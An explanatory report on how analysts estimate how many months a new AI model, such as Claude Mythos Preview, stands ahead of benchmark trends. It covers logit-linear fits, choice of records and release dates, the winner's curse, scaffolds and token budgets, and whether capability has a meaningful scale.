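# Estimating how many months a new AI model is ahead of the benchmark trend

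## What a months-ahead estimate is and how one is made

A months-ahead estimate is the number of months by which a new AI model is ahead of the trend in earlier models' scores on a standard test. To make one, an analyst extends the trend until it reaches the new model's score, then counts the months from the model's release to that date. If the trend had already passed the score by the release, the estimate is negative.

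The question became public in the spring of 2026. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced a large language model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, reports a "striking leap in scores" over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and says Anthropic withheld general release because of the large increase in capabilities. The company was most worried about the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access only to partner organisations, for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these included Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

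A model can be the strongest yet and still be no stronger than expected. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) called the model a step up, but in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. In early May, Point Estimate's newsletter post *How good is Mythos?* asked whether the public scores showed a jump or roughly the improvement to expect from recent progress.

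A milestone can mislead because a modest improvement can be enough to turn repeated failures into a first success. One example from the newsletter is The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, but Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the steps in the best of its ten attempts.

### Benchmarks, records and trend lines

The estimate is based on benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it solves. AISI's benchmarks include capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Because the tasks stay the same, an analyst can compare the score of a model from 2024 with that of one from 2026.

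Analysts fit the trend only to record scores, meaning scores higher than that of every model released earlier on the same benchmark (usually called "state of the art on release"). Most models never hold the top score on any benchmark, and many are small, cheap versions of larger ones, so a trend through all of them would reflect companies' product plans as well as the pace of the frontier. The trend line is a straight line fitted to the record scores against their release dates, usually after a change of scale. Extending the line gives a guess at what would have come next if progress had continued as before.

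In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models have become statistically indistinguishable and their scores lie near the highest level any model has reached. They found signs of saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. A saturated benchmark cannot show a jump, however large, because it has no room left above the old records. Point Estimate skipped the easiest tier of AISI's challenges for this reason.

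### Why months and not percentage points

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without web search. The previous record was 46.4%. Nobody can tell from the points alone whether a 10.4-point gain is large. Suppose records have been rising by two points a month on one benchmark and by half a point a month on another. A new model that scores six points above the trend on both is three months ahead on the first benchmark and a year ahead on the second.

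Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offered a simple account of why benchmarks move at different speeds. They gave every AI model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, α is high, and models go from solving almost nothing to solving almost everything over a short stretch of capability. If the tasks range from easy to very hard, α is low and scores creep upwards. So ten points on a high-α benchmark stand for less added capability than ten points at the same height on a low-α one.

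Converting the gap into time removes the difference, at least in theory. The logit transformation undoes the S-curve and turns each score into α(C − D). If the capability of record-setting models grows by g a month, their transformed scores grow by αg a month. A new model whose capability exceeds the trend by x scores αx above the trend line after the transformation. Dividing αx by αg gives x/g, the model's lead in months, which doesn't depend on the benchmark's α. Every benchmark should therefore give the same lead for the same model.

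A model's lead can differ from one benchmark to another. Ho and colleagues used a single capability number for simplicity and acknowledged that no single number captures what a model can do. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. Point Estimate put Mythos Preview roughly 1.2 months ahead on Humanity's Last Exam and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems. Dividing a model's gain by the trend's slope is also unreliable where records have hardly moved for a year, because the slope is close to zero and a modest gain becomes an enormous lead. One published estimate for Mythos Preview came out at ten months for this reason.

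### The method in five steps

Point Estimate's writer described the procedure in two sentences of a footnote. Spelled out, it goes like this.

1. Collect the pre-release records, that is, the record scores dated before the model under judgment. Point Estimate left out Mythos Preview and also two models that followed it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A new score that took part in the fit would pull the line towards itself and shrink its own lead.
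2. Fit a straight line to the logits of those records. The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, so the line never predicts a score above 100%. Each benchmark gets its own logit-linear trend.
3. Convert the gap into months. Take the new model's logit, subtract the value of the line on the model's release date, and divide by the line's slope per month. This quotient is the lead.
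4. Resample the records. Many benchmarks have only a handful of them, and a single record can tilt the line. In a bootstrap, a program refits the trend many times on data resampled from the original records and recalculates the lead each time. One resampled dataset, together with its results, is a draw.
5. Take the median across benchmarks. Within each draw, line up the leads from all the benchmarks and keep the middle one. The middle of all these medians is the headline figure, and their spread gives an idea of how far a different set of records might have moved it.

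For the cyber benchmarks, the headline estimate was 0.75 months ahead of the trend, or a little over three weeks, and 90% of the draws were 2.6 months or less. That is a much smaller lead than talk of an AI that could break into almost any computer on Earth would suggest.

The writer hedged the estimate heavily, calling the pooling "not really a formal meta-analysis, more like a sanity check" and the figures very rough because they depend on statistical assumptions that may not hold. A formal meta-analysis would normally give more weight to more precise results, whereas a plain median counts a benchmark with a few scattered records as much as one with a long and regular history. The low figure also has support apart from the pooling, because Mythos Preview's scores on two separate cyber benchmarks, CyberGym and Microsoft's CTI-REALM-50, fell almost exactly on the trend line. In June, the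 research group Epoch AI revisited the question, reviewing all the public evidence it could find on whether the model was a big leap in cyber capabilities.

### The precedent: years of progress at the old rate

Measuring a technological jump in time goes back at least to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers kept extending until 2020. They searched the history of technology for abrupt progress to judge how likely AI was to advance abruptly too. Their cases included bridges, explosives and telegraph cables, which share no unit of performance, so they expressed every jump as years of progress at the earlier rate.

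AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* divides the progress since the last data point by the past rate, then subtracts the years that passed. For example, if a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new device now reaches 800, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the past rate. Only five years passed, so the device came 95 years early. The researchers counted anything above ten years as a discontinuity and anything above a hundred as a large one. By this measure, the first nuclear weapons came about 7,000 years early in energy released per weight of explosive.

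One of the cases was the ImageNet contest, an AI benchmark in which programs label pictures. Every team in 2010 and 2011 got at least 25% of the images wrong; in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 16.4% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at 3 years of progress on the raw error rate, 4 years on its logarithm and 6 years on its reciprocal. The researchers distrusted the raw rate, since going from 50% wrong to 49% is presumably easier than going from 2% to 1%, but two years of earlier results could not show which of the other two scales was right. The choice of scale alone doubled the estimate, which is a warning for the rest of this report because the logit is also a choice of scale.

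AI Impacts measured a model's lead from the last data point, and Point Estimate measured it from a fitted line, so the two can disagree. If the previous record and the new model both stand two months above the line, the new model has made only the progress expected for the time elapsed. It is zero months ahead by AI Impacts' older rule and two months ahead by the fitted line. A lead over the fitted line is a position relative to the trend, so much of it can already have been present in the model's predecessor.

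The historical study also had thin data. For each jump, a researcher judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to mean much, and only 20 of the 88 jumps of ten years or more passed. Katja Grace of AI Impacts acknowledged in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that the methods relied on many judgments and that much of the data was somewhat unreliable. A bootstrap replaces part of that judgment with a calculation, but it can't show whether the underlying data are reliable.

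### What people use the estimates for

The obvious use of a months-ahead estimate is to check claims that AI progress is speeding up. This matters to Anthropic in particular because its safety policy covers a feedback loop in which AI systems accelerate the development of their successors. In the system card, Anthropic treated a general measure of acceleration as a way to rule out the loop, because if progress as a whole has not sped up, AI cannot have sped it up. Faster progress would not prove that the loop exists, since more staff or computing power would have the same effect. Anthropic's trend test did find an upward bend, which the company attributed to human research. A lead is weaker evidence of acceleration than a bend, because one model can land a month or two ahead of an unchanged trend by luck. It takes several models to establish that the slope has become steeper.

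A lead is also a forecast of when others will catch up. If a model is three months ahead and its rivals keep to the trend, one of them should match its score about three months after its release. Ho and colleagues applied this reasoning to companies. They found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 capability units of one another while the frontier was gaining 0.55 units a year, which puts the leading developers a few months apart. When a developer withholds a model that it considers too dangerous, defenders have this long to repair their software. Anthropic expected that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

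On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected, and Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that the OpenAI model was generally available. However, two successes against three is weak evidence that the two models were equally capable, and when AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts.

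Wide availability is harder to forecast than a matching score because it can depend on company and government decisions that a trend line fitted to benchmark scores cannot predict. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the general public, with safeguards that pass cybersecurity requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Three days later the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that users regained access on 1 July.

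## Choosing the scores and dates that make up the trend

A trend line depends on which scores go into it and what date each score gets. These choices can change a model's estimated lead by two months, which is more than the entire lead in some estimates for Mythos Preview.

An invented benchmark shows how much the choice of scores and dates affects the estimate. Eight models, A to H, came out over 13 months, and an analyst wants to judge a ninth, N, released in month 16, against the trend.

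| Model | Month of release | Score | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20% | yes |
| B | 2 | 18% | no |
| C | 3 | 28% | yes |
| D | 6 | 28% | no, equals C |
| E | 7 | 35% | yes |
| F | 10 | 47% | yes |
| G | 10 | 44% | no, F came out on the same day |
| H | 13 | 54% | yes |
| N | 16 | 70% | under judgment |

A straight line through the logits of the five records puts N 2.7 months ahead.

### What counts as a record

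*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) counts a model as a record only if it scored strictly higher than every earlier release. To forecast the benchmark scores of AI agents, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a slightly looser rule that counts a model if no earlier model scored higher. The looser rule includes D because it allows ties, and G because F came out on the same day, not earlier. Adding D and G to the fit increases N's lead from 2.7 to 3.0 months.

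Companies often release a model on the same day as a stronger, more expensive version. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored 156.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. That beat the previous best of 156.2, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6, so Epoch AI listed only the Pro version as a record. Epoch AI left GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 off the list of records for the same reason.

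The rule discards most of the data, since only 23 of the roughly 230 models in Epoch AI's September 2026 dataset set records. Ten of those records were among ordinary language models and 13 were among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Some of the other models fell just short, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 154.98 when the record was 155.07. The first Claude model to set a reasoning record was Fable 5 in June 2026, so a trend through the records is very different from a trend through Anthropic's own models.

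A model can also set a record by a margin much smaller than the uncertainty in its score. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, while the 90% interval around its score ran from 148.9 to 152.5. Revisions to the data can also change how models rank. GPT-5.2 was two points behind Gemini 3 Pro in an earlier Epoch AI dataset but a quarter of a point ahead by September.

Missing models cause a different error, because when a strong model is left out, a weaker one released later can be mistaken for a record. The research non-profit METR measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI models start to fail at it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, the list had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

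### Luck in the record scores

Luck affects every benchmark score. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss with different prompts and settings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much when the set-up stayed the same.

A record is the highest of several such scores, and picking the highest favours lucky ones, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates it with programs that guess coin flips. A single program has a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 flips right. If 1,000 programs try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%, and its owner may wrongly conclude that it can predict coin flips.

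Møllersen and Holsbø also simulated 1,000 programs that all had a true accuracy of 90%. The best of them scored 91.7% on average on a test of 3,000 items and 92.9% on a test of 1,000 items, because luck affects scores more on a shorter test. This bias exists even when only two models compete. It shrinks if the models differ in quality or tend to make the same mistakes. When the 3,000-item simulation included both conditions, the average top score fell to 91.0%. Language models share much of their training data and only a few compete for a record at any time, so their records are probably less inflated than the winning scores in a contest with 1,000 entries. But many of their benchmarks have only a few hundred questions, which increases the inflation.

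Lucky record scores raise the trend line, which makes a new model look less far ahead. They can also keep better models out of the data. In the simulation, a new program that was better by a statistically significant margin had only a 10% chance of reaching the average top score of the 1,000 worse ones. The new model's own score can also be lucky, especially if people chose to judge the model because it scored so high, and this makes its lead look too large. An analyst can't assume that the two errors cancel. Averaging repeated runs reduces the luck that varies from run to run. Epoch AI, for example, averages 16 runs for most models on GPQA Diamond.

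### Four ways of preparing the data

Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways, including the record rule, to test whether its conclusions depended on the choice of data.

Another, called named releases, uses the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whatever they scored, and leaves out minor variants. Because models aren't selected by score, the winner's curse doesn't arise, and a near miss such as Opus 4.6 stays in. But models that were behind the frontier when they were released lower the trend line, and someone has to decide which variants are minor.

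The daily maximum gives every day one data point, the best score available on that day, so each period counts in proportion to its length, however many models came out. An ordinary fit to the records weights each one equally, so a period with many records counts for more than an equally long period with few. Epoch AI's reasoning series, for example, has three records in its first six and a half months, and later four in under four months.

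The daily maximum stays flat between two records, although the companies are presumably making progress the whole time. Daily interpolation replaces each flat stretch with a straight line from one record to the next. According to Epoch AI, this keeps more frequent releases from mechanically looking like faster progress. If a company splits one large upgrade into four small ones, the daily maximum rises earlier even though the company ends up at the same level, while the interpolated line hardly changes.

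Flat stretches distort a months-ahead estimate more than uneven spacing does. On the invented benchmark, interpolation leaves N's lead at 2.7 months. The daily maximum, carried forward to N's release, raises it to 4.6 months, because the best available score on most days is an old one and the fitted line runs below the records. Epoch AI's broad conclusions about the pace of progress held under all four preparations, but they concerned the trend's shape, which can stay the same even when a change in its height alters a model's lead.

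### Leaving out the new model and its contemporaries

Point Estimate's rule is to fit the trend only to records set before the new model's release. This matters most when there are few records. If the analyst adds N to the five earlier records, the line rises towards N's score and becomes steeper, which reduces N's lead from 2.7 months to 1.2.

When two companies make the same leap within weeks of each other, including either model in the fit reduces the other's estimated lead, so leaving out N alone is not enough. Suppose a rival comes out one month after N and scores 71%. If the fit includes the rival but not N, N's estimated lead is 1.5 months. This is a good reason to exclude GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out 16 and 9 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Excluding them also allowed Point Estimate to measure the rivals against the same trend line. On the cyber benchmarks,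 GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead, compared with 0.75 for Mythos Preview.

Longer series are less sensitive to the inclusion of any one model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK's AISI, recalculated the doubling time of METR's task lengths since late 2024 as 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. AISI's own cyber estimate before Mythos Preview was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model moved it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

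### Which date to use

Pimpale and colleagues dated each model by its official public release. They saw no inherent reason why the date should affect a model's performance, but used it as a rough proxy for better algorithms and growing computing power. Release dates are the usual convention, and Point Estimate used them for every model except Mythos Preview. The public could not use that model, so Point Estimate used the date of its system card, 7 April.

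The choice goes straight into the result. Let y be the new model's logit, t its release month, a the height of the trend line in month 0 and b the line's slope per month. Then

lead = (y − (a + bt)) / b = (y − a)/b − t.

The term (y − a)/b is the month in which the line reaches the new model's score. On the invented benchmark that is month 18.7, and since N came out in month 16, its lead is 2.7 months. Dating N two months later, to month 18, reduces the lead by two months to 0.7, and dating it two months earlier, to month 14, increases the lead by two months to 4.7. These changes are the same however steep the line is.

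Mythos Preview had no general release in the weeks after its announcement, so its date can't simply be corrected. The nearest substitute is the public release of Fable 5 on 9 June, about two months after the announcement. With that date, Point Estimate's result on the cyber benchmarks would change from 0.75 months ahead of the trend to 1.3 months behind it. Even 9 June may be too early a date for public access to the cyber skills, given Fable 5's safeguards.

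The same problem arose before Mythos Preview. OpenAI presented results for its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 but did not release the model until 16 April 2025. Against Epoch AI's September 2026 trend, o3 was a little over one month ahead if dated by its release, and about five months ahead if dated by that first presentation. As Point Estimate noted, companies also commonly give a few business customers access weeks before everyone else.

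If every model, including the new one, were released three months after the company finished it, all the points would shift by the same amount and the lead would stay the same. In practice the delays differ, and companies mostly don't publish when they finished a model. A model held back for two months of safety testing gets a later date, and so a smaller lead, than an equally good one released quickly.

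The dates of the older records matter too. If the analyst dates H, the last record before N, to month 15 instead of 13, the line becomes flatter and N's lead rises from 2.7 to 4.7 months. Dates also differ between real datasets. Epoch AI dated the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was a record, to 9 April in one dataset and to 31 March in a later one. The two dates for Gemini 1.0 Pro are two months apart, 15 February 2024 and 13 December 2023, but that model was not a record, so its date had no effect on the record trend.

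The right date depends on what the estimate is for. General availability is the better date for estimating when ordinary attackers can use a capability. The completion date would be better for measuring the pace of research, if outsiders knew it. Comparing one model's announcement date with the public release dates of all the others doesn't cleanly serve either purpose, and Point Estimate acknowledges that the lead might be an artifact of this mismatch.

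### Scores from unequal tests

Two scores on the same benchmark can come from quite different tests. On coding and hacking benchmarks, much depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and got about 33%. With the best public scaffold, the same model scored 62.2%. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds also changed newer models' results on this benchmark, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The set of problems can differ too, as when OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 for its o3 score because of technical trouble.

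An analyst can test every model with one plain scaffold or take the best published score for each. Pimpale and colleagues did both. Using one plain scaffold makes the scores comparable but understates what the models can do. The best published scores show the real frontier, but they almost always come from different scaffolds, so part of the trend may reflect better scaffolds, and part of a new model's lead can come from unusually careful preparation by its developer.

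Token budgets raise the same difficulty. A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and a tester has to stop it after some number of them. When AISI estimates how long a hacking task a model can complete, it allows 2.5 million tokens per task to keep scores comparable over time. AISI acknowledges that this cap understates what newer models can do, since they benefit most from a larger budget. But without the cap, newer models succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate a task length.

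AISI has changed the token budgets over time for The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a corporate network. It reports that Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had five attempts of up to 100 million tokens and fifteen of up to 10 million. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o never had more than 10 million tokens per attempt.

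A trend line through each model's best attempt would partly reflect the growing number of attempts, so Point Estimate plotted the best results without one. A model that finishes the attack one time in ten has a 65% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, but only a 41% chance in five. The number of completed attacks was no more useful for a trend, because it was zero for every older model. Average steps per attempt are a fairer measure, since extra attempts make an average more precise without pushing it up. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Averages still depend on the token budget. For its index of cyber skills, Epoch AI kept only the runs with 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, which had clearly stopped improving long before its limit of 10 million tokens.

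Other cyber benchmarks count attempts in different ways. Some report pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single try, while OpenAI's internal attack simulations use pass@16, which counts a task as solved if any of 16 tries succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on any try scores 10% on pass@1 and 81% on pass@16. A trend can use either measure but should never mix them. Similarly, when OpenAI rebuilt the test set-up for its hacking challenges between o3 and GPT-5, Epoch AI treated the old and new results as two separate benchmarks.

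A model's name does not reliably identify the version a tester measured, either. Epoch AI's September data contain three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the one from May 2025 scored lower than the one from March. Testers also had two versions of Mythos Preview, and METR labels its result as coming from the early one. An analyst has to pair each score with the release date of the version that received it.

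Even giving each model the same number of tokens is only one way to make a test fair. At equal token budgets, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were almost tied on The Last Ones, but according to Point Estimate, Mythos Preview cost four to five times as much per token. WaveSpeed's *Mythos Pricing and Access* reports that Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million input tokens, and Gizmodo gives $5 for GPT-5.5. At those prices, 100 million input tokens cost $2,500 with Mythos Preview and $500 with GPT-5.5. For the same money, an attacker could run GPT-5.5 for five times as long, and AISI found that results were still improving with longer runs at the 100-million-token limit. Point Estimate concluded that GPT-5.5 might do substantially better than Mythos Preview on an equal-cost test.

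To turn this into a months-ahead estimate, an analyst would need a trend that compares models at equal cost, using each older model's price at release. Many of those models would reach AISI's token limit before their runs cost as much as Mythos Preview's, so someone would have to rerun them with larger token budgets.

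## Fitting a straight line to logit scores and converting a gap into months

A straight line through raw percentages eventually passes 100%, so analysts convert each score to a logit before they fit the line.

### From percentages to logits

The conversion starts from the odds of success. A model that solves 80% of the tasks succeeds four times for every failure, so its odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

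logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 50% has odds of 1 and a logit of 0. A score of 80% has a logit of 1.39, and 20% has a logit of −1.39. To turn a logit y back into a score, an analyst uses the inverse,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)),

which is the S-curve σ in the formula that Ho and colleagues used for benchmark scores.

Adding one logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.72, but it adds fewer percentage points as the score approaches 100%. Starting from 50%, successive one-logit gains raise a score to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Mythos Preview's 10.4-point gain over the previous record on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.42 logits, which made the odds of a correct answer about 1.5 times as high.

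The logit-linear trend is the line

logit(p) = a + bt,

where t is the month, a is the height of the line in month 0 and b is its slope. Undoing the logarithm gives odds = e^a × (e^b)^t. So a constant slope means that the odds of success grow by the same factor, e^b, every month. Drawn in percentages, the same trend is an S-curve. It climbs by roughly b·p(1 − p) a month, which is fastest at 50% and slows towards either end.

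### The fit, worked through

The calculation is easiest to follow on a second invented benchmark, which has a new record every three months.

| Month | Record score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −1.386 |
| 3 | 28% | −0.944 |
| 6 | 33% | −0.708 |
| 9 | 45% | −0.201 |
| 12 | 52% | 0.080 |
| 15 | 63% | 0.532 |

The usual fitting method is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If y stands for a record's logit, and t̄ and ȳ are the average month and the average logit, the formulas are

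b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

a = ȳ − b·t̄.

t̄ is 7.5 and ȳ is −0.438. The numerator is 19.76 and the denominator is 157.5, so the slope b is 0.1255 logits per month. The intercept a is −0.438 − 0.1255 × 7.5, or −1.379.

With this slope, the odds of success grow by about 13% a month and double every five and a half months. The score rises by 3.1 points a month when it is around 50%, but by only 1.1 points a month when it is around 90%.

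### From a gap in logits to a lead in months

A new model comes out in month 18 and scores 78%. On that date the height of the line is −1.379 + 0.1255 × 18 = 0.879, which converts back to 70.7%. The new model's logit is 1.266, so it stands 0.386 logits above the line. Dividing by the slope gives the lead:

lead = (logit(0.78) − a − b × 18) / b = 0.386 / 0.1255 ≈ 3.1 months.

The line reaches 78% in month 21.1, also 3.1 months after the release, because dividing the vertical gap by the slope of a straight line gives the horizontal distance to the line.

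An analyst can check the answer roughly in percentages. The model is 7.3 points above the trend, and at 70.7% the trend is rising by 2.6 points a month, so the lead is roughly 2.8 months. The true figure is a little higher because the S-curve flattens between 70.7% and 78%.

### Fitting the S-curve to the percentages

You can also find a and b by fitting the S-curve σ(at + b) directly to the benchmark scores, where a is the slope and b is the intercept. Pimpale and colleagues did this in the simplest of the six forecasting methods they compared. Ho and colleagues also fitted their formula to scores, using least squares. No simple formula gives the best fit, so a computer searches for the curve with the smallest sum of squared percentage-point errors. Fitting a line to the logits and fitting the curve to the scores both produce a logit-linear trend, so a chart with that label can come from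 either method.

On the invented benchmark, fitting the percentages instead of the logit scores also gives a lead of 3.1 months. The choice makes little difference here because the records all lie between 20% and 63%, where the S-curve is close to straight, and none is far from the trend.

Fitting to logits gives more weight to records near 0% or 100% than fitting to percentages does. A miss of one percentage point equals 0.04 logits at 50% but 0.21 logits at 95%. Least-squares fitting squares each miss, so in a logit fit a one-point miss at 95% counts about 28 times as much as one at 50%. In a percentage fit the two misses count the same, so the middle of the scale has far more influence on the slope.

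An early low score can make this effect large. Suppose another record model had solved 4% of the tasks in month −6. That score is 6.6 percentage points below the old trend, or more than one logit. Adding it to the logit fit makes the line much steeper and reduces the new model's lead from 3.1 months to 0.3. Adding it to the percentage fit only reduces the lead to 2.3 months.

The better method depends on how scores scatter around the trend. Weighting the logits equally makes sense if the typical scatter is the same number of logits everywhere. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, makes a similar assumption, using a single spread of 0.449 on a logit scale for all its benchmarks. Equal weights on the percentages would suit scatter that is constant in percentage points, which is hard to believe of a benchmark where the best models score 97%.

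The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ECI is a compromise between a plain logit fit and a percentage fit. It treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1, with a spread proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Random variation in the number of correct answers follows the same pattern. Measured in logits, a record at 95% then counts for roughly a fifth as much as one at 50%. The two would count equally in a plain logit fit, and the 95% record would count about a twenty-eighth as much in a percentage fit. Epoch's formula seems the most sensible of the three for a trend with records near 0% or 100%.

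### Reasons to use the logit

Logits keep the trend between 0% and 100%, although flawed questions can make the real ceiling lower. Item response theory, the branch of statistics examiners use to measure ability and question difficulty together, gives a deeper reason to use them. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly are the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Extra ability adds the same number of logits on every question, easy or hard. In this model, steady growth in AI capability produces a steady rise in logits.

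Some evidence supports using logits for AI benchmark scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and tried to predict hidden scores from the rest. They tested seven transformations of the scores with twelve prediction methods. Among the methods that could predict every missing score, the best used logits and had a typical error of 4.6 points. This suggests that benchmarks are related in a simple way on the logit scale, but it doesn't show that logits rise in a straight line over time.

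Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with their scores on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In logits, a model one unit better on the old test was 0.98 units better on the new one, so the harder test moved every model down by a similar amount. The same comparison gave 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the score. The probit, a similar transformation based on the bell curve, did about as well as the logit, at 1.04. Costa concluded that the limits at both ends of the score range do not make either the logit or the probit uniquely correct. Six models is a very small sample, and the 95% interval for the logit figure ran from 0.79 to 1.16.

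How well the logit of a single benchmark measures capability depends on the benchmark. Ho and colleagues tested how well these logits predict a different measure of capability, the logarithm of METR's task lengths. Scores on GPQA Diamond explained 75% of the variation. The median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average.

A straight line can fail to fit logit scores because a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. The Rasch model describes single questions, and a benchmark score is an average over many. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks have a difficulty of −3 and the other half a difficulty of 3. As capability rises from −3 to 3, models master the easy half and then make little progress, so the benchmark's logit rises on average by only 0.36 per unit of capability. From 3 to 6, as models master the hard half, it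 rises by 0.87 per unit. A model released during the second stretch would look far ahead of a trend fitted to the first, even if capability had grown at a constant pace.

Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* describes how this could happen on FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A 20-point jump might reflect a real advance in mathematical ability or a single new skill that lets a model solve 60 similar problems, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone. Vaintrob advises against extending trend lines on such benchmarks at all.

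### The missing y-axis

The objection also applies beyond individual benchmarks. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) argued that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability, meaning a scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of capability. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Without such a scale for capability, Lewis argued, people can rank models but can't say whether a model was a big or small leap, or whether progress is speeding up.

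School exams have the same problem. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics and another gets 4, the first is probably better at it, but this doesn't mean the first is 50% better. Teachers use the marks to rank pupils or decide who passes, which requires only the order.

The logit appears to solve this by assigning sizes to the steps. It puts 27% one unit below 50%, and 88% two units above. Lewis replied that these sizes come from the choice of curve, not from the data, and cited a comparison by Ho and colleagues between the S-curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores, a difference too small to show which fits better.

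In principle, data can show which curve fits better. Chess organisations switched from a bell-curve rating formula to the logistic one because weaker players won more often than the bell curve predicted. But that evidence came from rare upsets in very lopsided games. The equivalent for AI would be reliable scores near 0% and 100%, where benchmark results are particularly noisy.

Lewis considered the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because another reasonable curve would show much the same general rise in the ECI. The more serious problem is the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis saw no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all have the same relationship between score and capability. If each benchmark can have its own curve, the scores determine only the order of the models.

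Measuring in a natural unit does not guarantee that equal steps are equal amounts of capability either. METR measures task length in minutes. By Lewis's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a human 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 could complete half of those that take 719 minutes. If equal numbers of minutes were equal amounts of capability, the step between those two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI before it. On a logarithmic scale, the step is 1.3 doublings, which is much easier to believe.

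Successive doublings of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with the logarithm of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their difficulty scale also rests on a logistic formula, so Lewis could object to it as well. They accepted as an observed fact that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has grown exponentially over time.

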